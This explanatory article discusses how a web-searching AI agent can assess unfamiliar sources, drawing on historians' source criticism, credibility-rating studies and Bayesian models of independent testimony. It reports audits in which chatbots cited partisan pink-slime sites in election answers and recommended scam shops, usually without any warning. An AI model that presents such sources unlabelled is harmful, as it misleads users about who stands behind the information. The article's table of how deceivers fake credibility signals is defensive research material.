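2. Find the owner. The legal name is often in the privacy policy or terms of sale, even when the "About us" page leaves it out. Look it up in a company or charity register, then search for that name too.
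3. Look for the named staff somewhere the publisher doesn't control, such as an employer's website or a professional register. The best evidence is a page there that mentions the person's work for the site, because a deceiver can borrow a real doctor's name without her knowledge.
4. Check when the owner registered the domain, and compare the date with the history that the site claims.
5. Read archived copies in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. A sudden change of name, language or subject suggests a new owner.
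6. Search for a distinctive sentence from the page, which may reveal an earlier text that the author copied.
7. See who links to the site, and read the words around each link. A university may link to a page as recommended reading or as an example of a hoax.

A deceiver can fake nearly all of these signals, but some cost much more than others. The costs below are rough estimates.

| Signal | How a deceiver can fake it | Cost |
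|---|---|---|
| Coverage elsewhere | Write about the site on other sites they own, or pay for press releases | Low, but it is hard to buy a favourable investigation by a real newspaper |
| Named owner | Invent a name, or register a shell company | Nothing, or a small fee |
| Named staff | Generate portraits and biographies | Almost nothing, unless the agent checks with an employer or register |
| Old registration date | Buy an old domain | From a few pounds to thousands |
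| Archived copies | Buy a domain whose old pages suit the new purpose | The same, and the choice of domains is narrower |
| Links from other sites | Buy links, or build sites to supply them | Low for obscure sites, high for public bodies |

An old registration date doesn't show that a domain's present owner has had it all along. The date usually resets when a domain lapses completely and somebody else registers it, but it can stay the same if a buyer gets the domain at auction before it lapses completely. The agent needs the archived copies of the site to find out whether the owner has changed.

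A recent domain registration date is weak evidence by itself that a shop is fake. Suppose 90% of the unfamiliar shops an agent finds are honest, and that 10% of honest shops and 80% of fake ones have domains less than a year old. Out of 100 shops, 9 honest ones and 8 fake ones would have young domains. A young domain lowers the chance that a shop is honest from 90% to 53%, which is a good reason to investigate further. But an agent that rejected every shop with a young domain would reject more honest shops than fake ones.

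A registration date that contradicts the site's claimed history is much more suspicious. If the owner registered the domain last month but claims to have published a county newspaper since 1952, the agent should look for the newspaper's previous web address. A real newspaper that changed domains would normally have left an announcement, a redirect or decades of mentions by other people.

When a search finds nothing, the agent should consider how much coverage to expect. People would have written about the gift of half an empire, but many honest small sites get no coverage.

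### Links, audiences and hosting

Some researchers have tried to predict a site's reliability automatically from the links between sites. TrustRank, a method that Zoltán Gyöngyi, Hector Garcia-Molina and Jan Pedersen published in 2004, starts from a small set of sites that people have checked by hand. Each of these passes a share of its trust to the sites it links to, and those sites pass on a smaller share. The method depends on good sites rarely linking to spam. It was designed to filter out spam, and a site that isn't spam can still give inaccurate medical information.

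Like PageRank, this method gives a new site with no incoming links little or no credit. The first few links have a large effect on its score, so a deceiver can raise the score a lot by buying a link from a trusted site.

A site's readers may also provide evidence. Yamaya, Bhadani and colleagues, in *Political audience diversity and news quality*, combined NewsGuard's scores for 3,765 sites with the browsing records of 19,298 Americans who had agreed to share them. Each person had also placed themselves on a scale from 1 (strong Democrat) to 7 (strong Republican). The researchers measured the diversity of a site's audience mainly by the variance of these numbers:

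variance = average of (visitor's number − audience's mean)²

An audience of 15 strong Democrats and 15 strong Republicans has a mean of 4 and a variance of 9. An audience of 30 strong Republicans has a variance of 0, and so does an audience of 30 people who all put themselves exactly in the middle, so the measure can't distinguish a partisan audience from a uniformly moderate one.

Sites with more varied audiences tended to have higher NewsGuard scores, with a correlation of 0.32. The correlation between page views and scores was only 0.05, which is more evidence against favouring sources with large followings, as the models do. But 0.32 is modest, since it means audience diversity accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in scores. When the researchers counted every page view instead of every visitor, which gave frequent readers more influence, the correlation fell to 0.14. Other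 measures of diversity did worse than variance. NewsGuard's scores are also only an indirect measure of accuracy.

For a new site, the larger difficulty is getting the data. Yamaya and colleagues excluded sites visited by fewer than 30 people in their panel, which is about one panellist in 640. They hope the measure could help evaluate new sites, and a social network with millions of users might quickly record 30 visitors to one. But a retrieval agent normally has no access to anyone's browsing records.

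Hosting is the exception, because every site needs a domain, a server and usually a security certificate before anyone can read it. In *Identifying Disinformation Websites Using Infrastructure Features* (2020), Austin Hounsel and colleagues used such details to detect disinformation sites. Their method could in principle detect a site before it published anything, and a preliminary live trial did find some disinformation sites. But an honest newsroom with no money would also choose cheap hosting. These details are most useful for connecting sites to each other, for example when a supposedly independent newspaper shares an advertising account with a hundred others.

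### Partisan sites in election answers

Some sites pose as local newspapers while serving a political or commercial network. Journalists call them "pink slime", after a cheap meat filler, and they are a good test of whether agents make these checks. The Tow Center (2022), a journalism research centre at Columbia University, describes one such network, Metric Media, whose more than 1,200 sites claim to fill the gap left by shrinking local newspapers.

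Such networks no longer need many staff. Spin Class, in *The Tiny Israeli Start-Up Behind Hundreds of AI Pink Slime News Sites*, traced around 200 AI-written local news sites to Prism News, a four-person company. The sites repackaged real reporters' work and added errors. A reporter at Interlochen Public Radio, a Michigan station, uncovered one of them after it seemed to appear overnight.

In September 2026, NewsGuard's analysts published an audit in Politico of how chatbots handle partisan sites of this kind. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that the analysts collected 168 answers to election questions from seven chatbots. Of these, 48.2% cited at least one partisan site posing as local news, and only one answer identified such a site as partisan. In 7.7% of the answers, a partisan site was the only source the chatbot named in its text, although other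 links sometimes appeared below.

| Chatbot | Share of answers citing a partisan site |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 70.8% |
| Copilot | 54.2% |
| Perplexity | 54.2% |
| Claude | 50.0% |
| Gemini | 41.7% |
| Meta AI | 37.5% |
| Grok | 29.2% |

Each chatbot gave only 24 answers, so the percentages for Claude and Copilot differ by a single answer. NewsGuard also chose the twelve sites that the prompts involved, six left-leaning and six right-leaning. The audit therefore shows what happens when such a site is relevant, and probably overstates how often an ordinary voter would see one. Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of the answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. NewsGuard attributed this difference partly to the progressive networks having published much more.

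NewsGuard has a commercial interest in the result. In May it announced that its browser extension, which costs $4.95 a month, would display its ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini. Politico did not repeat the audit. The finding about missing labels is probably the most solid, because anyone with the answers could check whether a chatbot had mentioned a site's backers.

An agent could have learned from a local newspaper who was behind two sites covering Alaska's Senate race, The Alaska Independent and The Alaska Navigator. On August 7 the Juneau Independent reported that American Independent Media was behind The Alaska Independent and that One Nation, a Republican-aligned group, was behind The Alaska Navigator. It also reported that The Alaska Independent's owner had registered the site's domain on May 30, and that the site had no connection to the Juneau Independent.

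After August 7, an agent could have learned who ran either site by searching for the site's name and reading the newspaper's report. In the ten weeks before that, it would have had to rely on the site's recent registration date and whatever it could find out about the owner on its own. Local reporters did the external criticism in both Alaska and Michigan, and an agent would have a much harder job where no reporters do this work.

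A chatbot can cite a partisan site without giving a false answer, and ordinary search has similar problems. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a test that the American broadcaster ran with NewsGuard. The chatbots failed less often than search engines, and mostly cited state-controlled and state-aligned media about as often as search engines did. However, failure meant something different for each. A chatbot could fail by repeating a false story or not correcting a false premise, while a search engine failed if the relevant links on its first page offered only false information.

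### Fake shops in shopping answers

Futurism reported that ChatGPT had recommended fake copies of the website of Russell & Bromley, a British shoe and handbag retailer that went into administration in January 2026. The retailer Next absorbed the brand, so no official site remained to compete with the copies. An agent could have avoided the fakes by searching for news about the company before looking for its products.

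Podqi, a San Francisco company, tested this more systematically in September 2026. It asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity where to buy products from 151 brands, whether the brands shipped abroad and what their regional websites were. *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that risky sites appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's.

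SecurityLab's *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины* (2026) reports that Podqi collected 6,795 chatbot answers over two rounds and that about 9% included a risky site. Of those answers, 57% recommended the site, 34% mentioned it without a warning and 9% advised against it. The chatbots therefore recommended a risky site in about 5% of all answers. ChatGPT gave a warning in 24% of its answers that included a risky site, more often than Gemini or Perplexity.

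Podqi sells brands a service that finds and takes down infringements of their intellectual property, according to *Podqi*, an entry in Stanford Law School's directory of legal technology. A high count of dangerous shops is good advertising for such a service. Podqi also had some freedom in deciding what to count as risky, and it included abandoned domains and sellers of suspected counterfeits as well as impostors. An abandoned domain does no immediate harm, but a scammer could buy it later, while people are still reading the old recommendation.

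The share of answers with risky sites fell from 12% in the first round to 7% in the second, also in September. SecurityLab adds that Podqi used prepared questions and did not measure whether anyone lost money. Google and OpenAI responded that they were still improving their protection against deceptive sites, and Perplexity cited its strong results in independent tests.

The pattern of errors is useful even if the totals are uncertain. Risky sites appeared about half as often for well-known brands as for small ones, which probably have fewer genuine pages for a search to find. Risky sites appeared in 16% of answers to questions about regional shops and international delivery. Some chatbots invented regional sites for brands that had none. Perplexity called an unrelated site the official shop of the clothing brand Stüssy and guaranteed that its products were authentic.

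An agent can prevent many of these mistakes by starting from the brand's main website, once it has confirmed the address through a source such as a company register or an established newspaper. If the brand has a shop in Germany, the main site will normally link to it. A link from the shop to the main site doesn't show that the shop is genuine, because any impostor can add one.

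## Reading the document and sampling the archive

An agent that has confirmed who published a page still has to decide which statements on it to believe. A real company with a real address can publish false figures about its own product. Langlois and Seignobos warned that once people know a document is authentic, they tend to accept its contents, although authenticity only concerns where the document came from.

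Historians next judge the author's knowledge and motives, a step called internal criticism. Langlois and Seignobos insist on doing this separately for each statement, since an author can be right about one thing and mistaken or lying about the next. In a record of a sale, they would examine the date, place, seller, buyer, object and price one by one. The American historian Louis Gottschalk later gave the same advice, even for generally credible authors.

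### A blog post, statement by statement

Suppose a user asks an agent whether the Tarn 6, a fictional heat pump, copes with cold weather. The agent finds a post by the owner of a two-person heating firm about her first winter installing the pump. She published it on 20 April. The agent has already confirmed that the firm exists and that she wrote the post.

| Her statement | Could she know? | What does she gain? | How far to believe it |
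|---|---|---|---|
| The council's grant scheme had closed when she installed the first pump in October | Yes | Nothing | Very likely true |
| Two of her 14 pumps stopped working in the January frost | Yes, customers would have called her | It seems to hurt her | Probably true, if she has no hidden motive |
| It was −11°C on 9 January | Only if she wrote it down or looked it up | A colder night excuses the breakdowns | Check a weather record |
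| Customers' heating bills fell by 40% | Only if she saw bills from before and after | More sales | Don't rely on it without the bills |
| It is the quietest pump on the market | Not unless she measured the others | More sales | Ignore it |
| The manufacturer has moved its factory to Poland | Only from someone else | Little | Find out who told her |

The breakdowns are easy to observe, but the 40% saving is an average, which nobody can observe directly. Langlois and Seignobos advise asking whether the person who produced such a figure had enough data and used it properly. Here the agent should check how many bills she compared and whether she allowed for one winter being milder than another.

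The manuals also warn against trusting accounts that follow a set formula too closely. Langlois and Seignobos suspected that many reporters used the programme to write up meetings they had not attended. An agent can check for this by comparing an article about a council meeting with the published agenda. If every detail in the article is also on the agenda, the writer may not have been there.

Langlois and Seignobos thought the most important thing about an observation was when it was written down, and they treated memoirs written years later like second-hand documents. The heating post appeared more than three months after the frost, but that matters little if the owner copied the temperature from a log entry she made that morning. So the agent needs the date of the original entry as well as the date of publication.

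Langlois and Seignobos tell the historian to judge an author's motives by what she thought she would gain, which may differ from what the reader would want in her place. She may also be serving a group. For example, an installer who belongs to a trade association might exaggerate the benefits of all heat pumps, including those she doesn't sell.

A statement that damages its author's interests is usually more credible, since people rarely lie to make themselves look bad. But a reader can easily misjudge those interests. Langlois and Seignobos give the example of Charles IX of France, who falsely claimed to have organised the St Bartholomew's Day massacre. He meant it as a boast, though it looks like a confession to a modern reader. If the heating engineer has since switched to selling a rival pump, reporting the two breakdowns helps her business. She might also admit a small fault to make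 the 40% saving more believable. The agent should check what else she sells before counting the admission in her favour.

She mentions the closed grant scheme only to explain why her first customer paid full price, so she had no reason to distort it. Gottschalk illustrates this kind of incidental detail with an advertisement for "A and B Coffee", supposedly on sale at any reliable grocer's at an unusual price. A reader may doubt all of this except that a brand called A and B Coffee exists. However, even a liar has to surround the lie with ordinary facts, so a correct remark about the grant doesn't support the claim about bills.

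The agent could reasonably tell the user that one installer reported two failures among 14 pumps in a hard frost. The agent has almost no evidence about savings.

### Rules that historians dispute

Historians broadly agree on these principles but not on the exact rules. A seven-step summary credited to Bernheim and to Langlois and Seignobos allows the historian to trust a whole account if outside authorities confirm part of it and nobody can check the rest. Gottschalk's advice contradicts this rule, and so does Langlois and Seignobos's own book.

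The generous rule may be tolerable for a medieval chronicler who never expected anyone to check him, but it is dangerous on the web, where an agent following it would trust the clinic that listed 40 correct details and one false success rate.

Historians also disagree about stories that have passed through many people. Langlois and Seignobos reject every statement that began as legend, because they see no way to separate its true parts from the invented ones. Garraghan would accept an oral tradition under certain conditions, for example if many people must have known about the public event it describes, and critics who would have challenged a false account never did. Gottschalk allows second-hand testimony if the historian can identify the original witness and show that the later writer reported it accurately. Gottschalk's rule suits an AI agent best, because the agent can often trace a web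 anecdote back to the first post.

These rules come from historians' experience, and few have been tested in experiments to see whether statements that pass them are true more often. Psychologists have studied a related question: how much people discount what a source says when the source has a motive.

### Whether models notice motives

In *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) adapted some of those psychology experiments for language models. In the first experiment, two players estimated how many more blue circles than yellow ones an image contained. The second player then saw a number from the first player and could revise the estimate. The number was sometimes deliberate advice and sometimes the first player's actual answer, which the second player had "spied".

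Like people, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet changed their estimates more when they spied on the other player's answer than when that player gave them advice. This is consistent with the historians' preference for incidental information. But when the models reasoned step by step before answering, they moved further towards the other player's number in both cases, usually much further than people did.

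In the second experiment, people ranging from strangers to close companions recommended options in finance, property and medicine, and earned different amounts for doing so. The researchers compared the models' opinions with a mathematical account of how a rational listener should respond. It assumes that a speaker weighs the listener's reward against her own:

joint reward = λ × listener's reward + (1 − λ) × speaker's reward

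Here λ is the speaker's benevolence, from 0 (entirely selfish) to 1 (entirely altruistic). The speaker is more likely to recommend an option when its joint reward is higher. The listener then infers from the recommendation what the option is probably worth.

Suppose the Tarn 6 is worth 2 points to a customer and 10 to the installer, while a rival pump is worth 5 to the customer and nothing to the installer. If λ, the weight the installer gives to the customer's benefit, is 0.9, the Tarn 6 scores 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 10 = 2.8 and the rival scores 4.5, so she would probably recommend the rival. If λ is 0.5, the Tarn 6 scores 6 and the rival 2.5, so she would probably recommend the Tarn 6, even though it is worse for the customer. A customer who knows about her profit and doubts her benevolence should learn very little from her advice.

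Models that answered without extended reasoning did well in these simple scenarios. Their judgements correlated with the rational account at above 0.78 and with people's judgements at above 0.9. Reasoning models were less consistent, with correlations of 0.32 to 0.72 with the rational account.

The models did much worse on real advertisements. When they judged products from transcripts of 300 sponsored segments in YouTube videos, the correlation between their judgments and the rational account fell below 0.2. Wu and colleagues found that the extra material in the transcripts partly distracted the models from who was speaking and why. Instructions to attend to the speaker's intentions and incentives improved the results substantially.

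The models in the first experiment are now old, and newer ones may do better, but the remedy takes so little effort that it is worth using anyway. Before an agent relies on an unfamiliar page, a developer can have it write down who benefits if the reader believes each important statement.

### Why good writing is weak evidence

Langlois and Seignobos dismissed the "accent of sincerity" as a reason to believe a statement, because a practised liar may have more of it than an honest person who is unsure. They said that precise details don't show that a statement is accurate either, only that its author has imagination or nerve.

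Careful prose used to be some evidence of effort. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026) examined manuscripts from three research archives and found that those written with a language model's help used more complex language. Complex writing was associated with better peer review results in papers written without a model's help, but with worse results in papers written with it. Promotional language showed the same pattern.

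This suggests that readers can no longer use complex writing as a shortcut for judging the quality of research, though it isn't direct evidence of that quality, because peer reviewers can be wrong. Polish shouldn't count against a page either, because an honest researcher writing in a second language has good reason to use a language model.

Language models may reward complex writing. *Which stylistic features fool ChatGPT research evaluations?* (Kousha and Thelwall, 2026) compared the quality scores ChatGPT gave journal articles, based on their titles and abstracts, with scores from British expert assessors. In many fields, long, complex abstracts were more closely associated with higher scores from ChatGPT than with higher scores from the experts. The study didn't test whether the language caused the higher scores.

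Earlier research pointed to a different weakness. For *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024), Wan, Wallace and Klein collected real web pages that gave opposite answers to contentious questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. They gave five models one paragraph supporting "yes" and one supporting "no", and recorded which answer each chose.

A paragraph's win rate was the share of these contests in which the model agreed with it. For example, a paragraph that faced six opponents, once in each order, and won 9 of the 12 contests had a win rate of 75%. The researchers used only paragraphs that had faced at least five opponents.

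For four of the five models, all except GPT-4, a paragraph's win rate rose strongly with how closely its meaning matched the question. Readability made no difference. The researchers then had another model edit the paragraphs, and compared each edit with a harmless one that added "Thanks for reading!" at the end. Adding scientific references or rewriting the text in a neutral tone did not raise the win rate and sometimes lowered it. Adding an opening line stating that the text was about the question raised it considerably.

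Some of this indifference to references may have been correct, because a model had added them to existing paragraphs and they weren't a sign of more research. The gain from the opening line is harder to defend, since the line contained no evidence.

All five models are long out of date, and the test was narrow because it hid web addresses and publication dates and told the models to use only the text. Relevance sways models, but so does the named source, which had a strong effect on the models in *Whose Facts Win?*.

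How a model judges a text also seems to depend on its task. Wan and colleagues found that models' ratings of how convincing a paragraph was had little relation to which paragraphs they sided with. A model grading a text may attend to its style, as ChatGPT apparently did with abstracts, while a model answering a question may follow the page that addresses it most directly. Neither involves checking whether the text's references exist and support it, which an agent with a search tool can do.

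### Building a record from old articles

If an unrated source has an archive, the agent can also check a sample of its past articles. These are often easier to check than new ones because the outcome is now known. If the heating engineer wrote in 2024 that a certain pump would have its safety certificate by the summer, the agent can check the certifier's register to see whether it did.

If an unfamiliar blog has 60 earlier posts, the agent should first compare them with archived copies of the site. A new owner might have written all 60 in one afternoon and backdated them, or kept a previous owner's posts to look established. Posts from before a change of owner are no evidence of the current owner's credibility.

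The agent should then choose random posts on the same subject, because a search engine or the blog's front page may show the best ones first. In each post, it should check a statement similar to the one it wants to rely on.

Suppose the agent checks one product claim in each of 12 posts, confirms seven, refutes one and can't settle four. Under the Beta model, with the low Beta(1, 3) prior for sellers' claims about their own products, the estimate rises from 0.25 to 8/12, or 0.67. The agent should leave the four unsettled claims out of both counts but record them. If they are the four most profitable claims, 0.67 is too high.

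A sample of 12 can still miss a bad source. If one article in ten contains a serious falsehood, the agent would need to check 29 randomly chosen articles to have a 95% chance of finding at least one falsehood. That is a lot of checking for one answer, so it makes most sense for a source the agent will use repeatedly.

### Rating a site automatically from its articles

The July 2026 paper *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* describes DCEF, a system that automates much of this work. Its designers collected 25,141 English-language articles from 300 domains. More than half the articles were about politics and current affairs. Media Bias/Fact Check rates 100 of the domains low, 100 medium and 100 high for credibility.

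The system never receives the domain's name, which keeps the model from simply repeating a reputation. Llama 3.3 70B reads each article and makes four judgements:

- Whether the article is factual, mixed or misleading, compared with what a Google search returns.
- Whether it uses propaganda techniques, such as appeals to fear.
- Whether the headline misrepresents the text.
- Whether it is politically biased.

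DCEF then gives newer articles more weight:

weight = 1 / (year of the site's newest article − year of this article + 1)

For each judgement, the method adds up the weights of the articles in each category and divides by the total. A decision tree then applies up to five yes/no tests to these figures to reach a rating of low, medium or high. The tree is trained on domains that already have ratings.

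The paper's example of the site act.tv shows how weighting newer articles more heavily can let one mistake change a site's rating. The researchers had five of its articles, one from 2025 and four from 2016. The 2025 article has a weight of 1, and each of the others has 1/(2025 − 2016 + 1), or 0.1. The weights add up to 1.4, so the newest article carries 1/1.4 = 0.71 of the total and each old one 0.071. Llama wrongly labeled the newest article factual instead of mixed, which raised the site's rating from medium to high.

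In repeated tests on domains left out of training, the system matched Media Bias/Fact Check's rating an average of 88% of the time with the weights and 83% without them. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched the rating 59% of the time when it read up to five articles from each domain.

The most relevant test for unknown sources used 60 domains, 30 of them new, whose articles had all appeared after Llama's release. Llama failed to identify where the articles came from in any of three attempts. DCEF matched the human rating for 55 of the 60 domains (92%) and was off by one level on the other five. GPT-5.5, using its prior knowledge of the domains, matched about 56%.

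This is the best evidence so far that an agent can rate a new site from its content. But the test covered only 60 domains, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 82% to 96%. DCEF also had an advantage over GPT-5.5 because its decision tree had learned from hundreds of examples how Media Bias/Fact Check separates low, medium and high ratings. GPT-5.5 had no such training and was given no articles in this test.

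The decision tree relied mostly on two figures, the weighted shares of factual articles and of articles free of propaganda. It did not use the page design score and hardly used the site's rank by incoming links. Using only the five most important figures gave the same accuracy as using all of them. An agent with limited time could therefore start by checking articles for factual accuracy and propaganda techniques.

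### What the 92% leaves out

The figure measures agreement with a single rater. Because Media Bias/Fact Check's credibility label depends on more than accuracy, a system could match it perfectly and still misjudge an accurate partisan newcomer. The researchers defend the choice by citing the rater's wide coverage, its published method and its 0.81 correlation with NewsGuard. They also had three postgraduate students judge 100 articles, and Llama's four judgements correlated with the students' majority view at 0.82 to 0.96. But the students were given the evidence for the factual check, so this didn't test whether the search had found good evidence.

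The search has other weaknesses. The researchers acknowledge that its results change from day to day, which makes the test hard to repeat. A search for an article could also return copies of that article, which would agree with it. If no other outlet has covered a story, the search may find nothing that supports it, and Llama could mark honest original reporting as mixed or misleading.

DCEF's ratings were least reliable for sites with few articles. In one round of testing, it misjudged 11 of 91 domains, all of which had fewer than eight articles. Fox News, which Media Bias/Fact Check rates low, got a high rating because the researchers had only one of its articles, and that one was neutral and factual. The researchers recommend using more than eight recent articles. New sites are the most likely to have too few, in which case an agent should report that it has too little evidence to give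 a rating.

The weights make no difference for a site in its first calendar year, since every article gets a weight of 1. They also change abruptly at New Year, when an article from December 31 gets half the weight of one from January 1. And they don't solve the problem of revived domains. If a site has 100 articles from a respected owner in 2016 and five from a new owner in 2026, the old articles still carry about 65% of the total weight.

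The equal numbers of low, medium and high domains are also artificial. Real search results will have a different mix, which changes how often a "high" rating is correct.

### Applying experts' criteria to the text

Pratelli, Bianchi and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model can apply the separate criteria that professional raters use. In *Evaluation of Reliability Criteria for News Publishers with Large Language Models*, they gave GPT-4o 352 articles from 34 Italian publishers, with publisher and author names removed. Two people from a group of three trained annotators also judged each article.

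The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for lucky matches:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa measures agreement between raters, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. On articles where the human annotators agreed with each other, GPT-4o's kappa with them was 0.71 for whether the text attacked a person or group, but only 0.21 for bias and 0.17 for sensational language, both rated on four-point scales. GPT-4o tended to rate articles as more biased and more sensational than the humans did.

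When the researchers reduced the four options to two, such as "biased" or "unbiased", the figures rose to 0.48 and 0.55. Some of that gain comes from near misses on the four-option scale now counting as matches. The result still suggests that an agent should ask a model for simple judgements rather than fine grades. None of the criteria involved checking facts, so good agreement on all of them would not show that an article is true.

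McElroy, de Oliveira and Brogly (2025), in *Classification of worldwide news articles by perceived quality, 2018-2024*, used far more data and left out the criteria. They labelled 1.4 million articles from 579 sites as higher or lower quality according to the combined scores from Lin and colleagues, then trained classifiers to predict the label from the text. The best classifier was right 87% of the time using only the first 256 tokens of an article, roughly 200 words.

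The dividing line was a score of 0.83, so "lower quality" included some fairly respectable sites. More importantly, McElroy and colleagues describe splitting the data between training and testing by article rather than by site. If articles from the same site appeared in both groups, the classifier could have learned to match a site's house style to its label, which wouldn't help with a publisher absent from the training data. A fair test for unknown sources has to keep every article from the test sites out of training, as the DCEF researchers did with their 60 domains.

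## Checking a claim against independent sources

An agent can sometimes accept a claim without deciding whether the site that published it is reliable, if several other independent sources confirm it. Sources are independent if they did not get the claim from each other or from a common origin. A hundred sources that all repeat the same report may provide no more evidence than one.

### What one report is worth

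Suppose a trade website the agent has never seen claims that the company behind the Tarn 6, the fictional heat pump, raised its prices this year and has moved its factory to Poland. The agent thinks the first claim has a 50% chance of being true. It gives the second a 5% chance, because companies seldom move factories.

The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann proposed a model for such cases in 2003, and Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch (2020) explain it plainly in *The Impact of Partial Source Dependence on Belief and Reliability Revision*. The model assumes that a source is either reliable and always reports the truth, or unreliable and reports at random. The agent doesn't know which kind it has found, so it uses each report to update its opinion of both the claim and the source.

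Let h be the claim's prior, r the probability that the source is reliable, and a the probability that an unreliable source affirms the claim. If the claim is true, the source affirms it with probability r + (1 − r)a, because a reliable source always does and an unreliable one sometimes does. If the claim is false, only an unreliable source affirms it, with probability (1 − r)a. Bayes' rule then gives both new probabilities:

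probability of the claim = h(r + (1 − r)a) / (hr + (1 − r)a)

probability that the source is reliable = hr / (hr + (1 − r)a)

If r and a are both 0.5, the website's report of the price rise raises the probability of that claim from 0.50 to 0.375/0.50, or 0.75. Its report of the factory move raises the probability of that claim from 0.05 to only 0.0375/0.275, or 0.14, and lowers the agent's trust in the website from 0.50 to 0.025/0.275, or 0.09.

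In general, a report lowers trust in the source if h is smaller than a, and raises it if h is larger. The report of the price rise leaves trust unchanged because h and a are both 0.5.

The value of a depends on what an unreliable source would want to publish. A dishonest shop will probably call its pump the quietest on the market whether or not it is, so a might be 0.9. One such report would raise the probability of a claim from 5% to only 10%.

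### More reports

Suppose other unfamiliar sites also report the move to Poland. One found the new address in a company register, and another interviewed a worker who had lost her job. With r and a still at 0.5, each site is three times as likely to report the move if it happened (0.75 against 0.25). Each independent report therefore triples the odds:

| Independent sites reporting the move | Probability of the move | Trust in the first site |
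|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 0.59 | 0.39 |
| 4 | 0.81 | 0.54 |

The first site has published nothing more, but trust in it recovers because others support its surprising claim.

People seem to reason in roughly this way. Madsen and colleagues asked 100 people how likely a stock market crash was within six months, then told them that one economist after another was certain it would happen. Participants' trust in the first economist fell after her prediction and recovered as two others agreed with her. This supports the model as a description of how people think, but it doesn't show that reasoning this way leads them to the truth.

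Agreement on an odd detail can be especially strong evidence. *Testimony* (2003), a chapter by Bovens and Hartmann, discusses how independent witnesses can make an implausible report more credible than a plausible one. Suppose there are 100 equally likely figures for how many people the new factory could employ, and an unreliable site would pick one at random, so h and a are both 0.01. If two independent sites give the same figure, the probability that it is right is 0.99. If two sites report the price rise, the probability of that claim is only 0.90, because unreliable sites are more likely to agree by chance on a yes/no question than on an exact number.

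All these figures hold only if the sources are independent. If five sites copied the first one without checking, they would have done so whether or not the factory had moved, so the probability stays at 0.14. The models in *Whose Facts Win?* got this wrong when a repeated table overturned their preference for government sources.

An agent that is unsure whether one site copied another can give the second site's report partial weight. If there is a 50% chance that the second site copied the first, its report raises the probability that the claim is true from 0.14 to 0.18. An independent report would raise it to 0.32.

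### How to recognise a copy

Shared errors are the best sign that one source copied another. Suppose sites get a pump's weight wrong 5% of the time, and there are ten equally likely wrong figures. Two independent sites would then publish the same wrong figure once in 4,000 cases. If one always copied the other, they would do so once in 20 cases, which is 200 times as often. Agreement on the correct weight is almost no evidence of copying, since accurate sites agree anyway. To detect copying, the agent therefore needs details it can recognise as mistakes, such as a misspelled name or an impossible date.

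Long stretches of identical wording suggest copying, but a language model can reword an article in seconds, so different wording no longer suggests separate reporting. Comparing the facts works better. If two articles give the same five details in the same order, and neither adds anything, they probably come from the same source.

Dates help show who could have copied whom, though the earliest archived copy is safer evidence than the date on the page. If a dozen articles appear within an hour of a press release, they are probably all based on it.

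For each article, the agent should check where the writer got the information. If ten articles rely on the same company spokesperson, the agent has one source. If two reporters interviewed her separately, their articles independently confirm what she said, but not that it was true.

Sources can also have a weakness in common even when they don't repeat the same text. Madsen and colleagues told their participants that the three economists had all studied at the same school. This reduced participants' belief in the crash, and reduced it further if the school had a bad reputation. In a second experiment, another 100 people also took a shared school into account when they did not know how good it was.

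In the extreme case, the three sites reporting the move to Poland are either all reliable or all unreliable, though each unreliable site still flips its own coin. Their reports would then bring the probability to 0.32, the same as two fully independent reports. Three blogs written with the same language model might be like this, since they could repeat the model's mistakes without copying each other.

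### Whether distrust of surprises protects false beliefs

Slate Star Codex's *Confirmation Bias As Misfire Of Normal Bayesian Reasoning* gives an everyday example of the same reasoning. If a friend in Berkeley says she saw a coyote near her house, the writer believes her, because coyotes live in the hills nearby. If she says she saw a polar bear, he assumes she is mistaken, lying or hallucinating. It's hard to say what he should do instead, even though this looks like confirmation bias.

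An agent can misjudge a source when it is wrong about what is likely. If it gives a true claim a 5% chance, its trust in an honest site that reports the claim will fall from 0.50 to 0.09. If the site then reports a second claim that the agent gives a 50% chance, the agent will raise that chance only to 55%, rather than the 75% it would have reached with its original trust. An agent could keep a false belief for a long time by distrusting everyone who contradicts it.

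Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018) point out in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* that someone who distrusts a source for making surprising claims is judging it by an expected track record, since nobody has shown that the claims are false. There are far more claims that merely sound unlikely than claims the listener knows to be wrong, so this habit could greatly polarise opinion.

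In experiments, people read claims such as that Valium is one of the best remedies for a severe cough. Expected claims raised people's opinion of the source in both experiments that tested this, but unexpected claims clearly lowered it in only one. People believed a claim less after an unreliable source made it, such as a drug addict giving medical advice.

That last result fits a model by Olsson and Angere, in which a source can be wrong so often that its report is evidence for the opposite. It doesn't fit Bovens and Hartmann's model, in which an unreliable source is no worse than chance. According to Collins and colleagues, simulated groups that follow Olsson and Angere's model typically split into opposing camps.

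An agent can treat an unreliable page as no evidence, unless it has checked enough of the source's claims to know that they are usually false. In Bovens and Hartmann's model, a surprising report still makes the claim slightly more probable, and independent reports can make up for a bad starting guess. This helps less when only one source has reported the news.

An agent can also judge a source by waiting to see whether its claim turns out to be true. *Expectation-Based Bayesian Belief Revision* (Merdes, 2018) gives the example of a pregnancy test, whose reliability people can eventually judge by comparing its results with what happened. But an agent often has to answer before the outcome is known. *How good is your evidence and how would you know?* (Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow, 2018) uses simulations to compare learning from outcomes with learning from expectations. It reports conditions in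 which people can misjudge their evidence and still reach accurate beliefs, and others in which no strategy helps.

A language model should be especially cautious about recent events. If its training ended before the factory moved, a true report of the move will look surprising. It should take h from current evidence where it can, and restore a source's credibility if its surprising claim turns out to be true.

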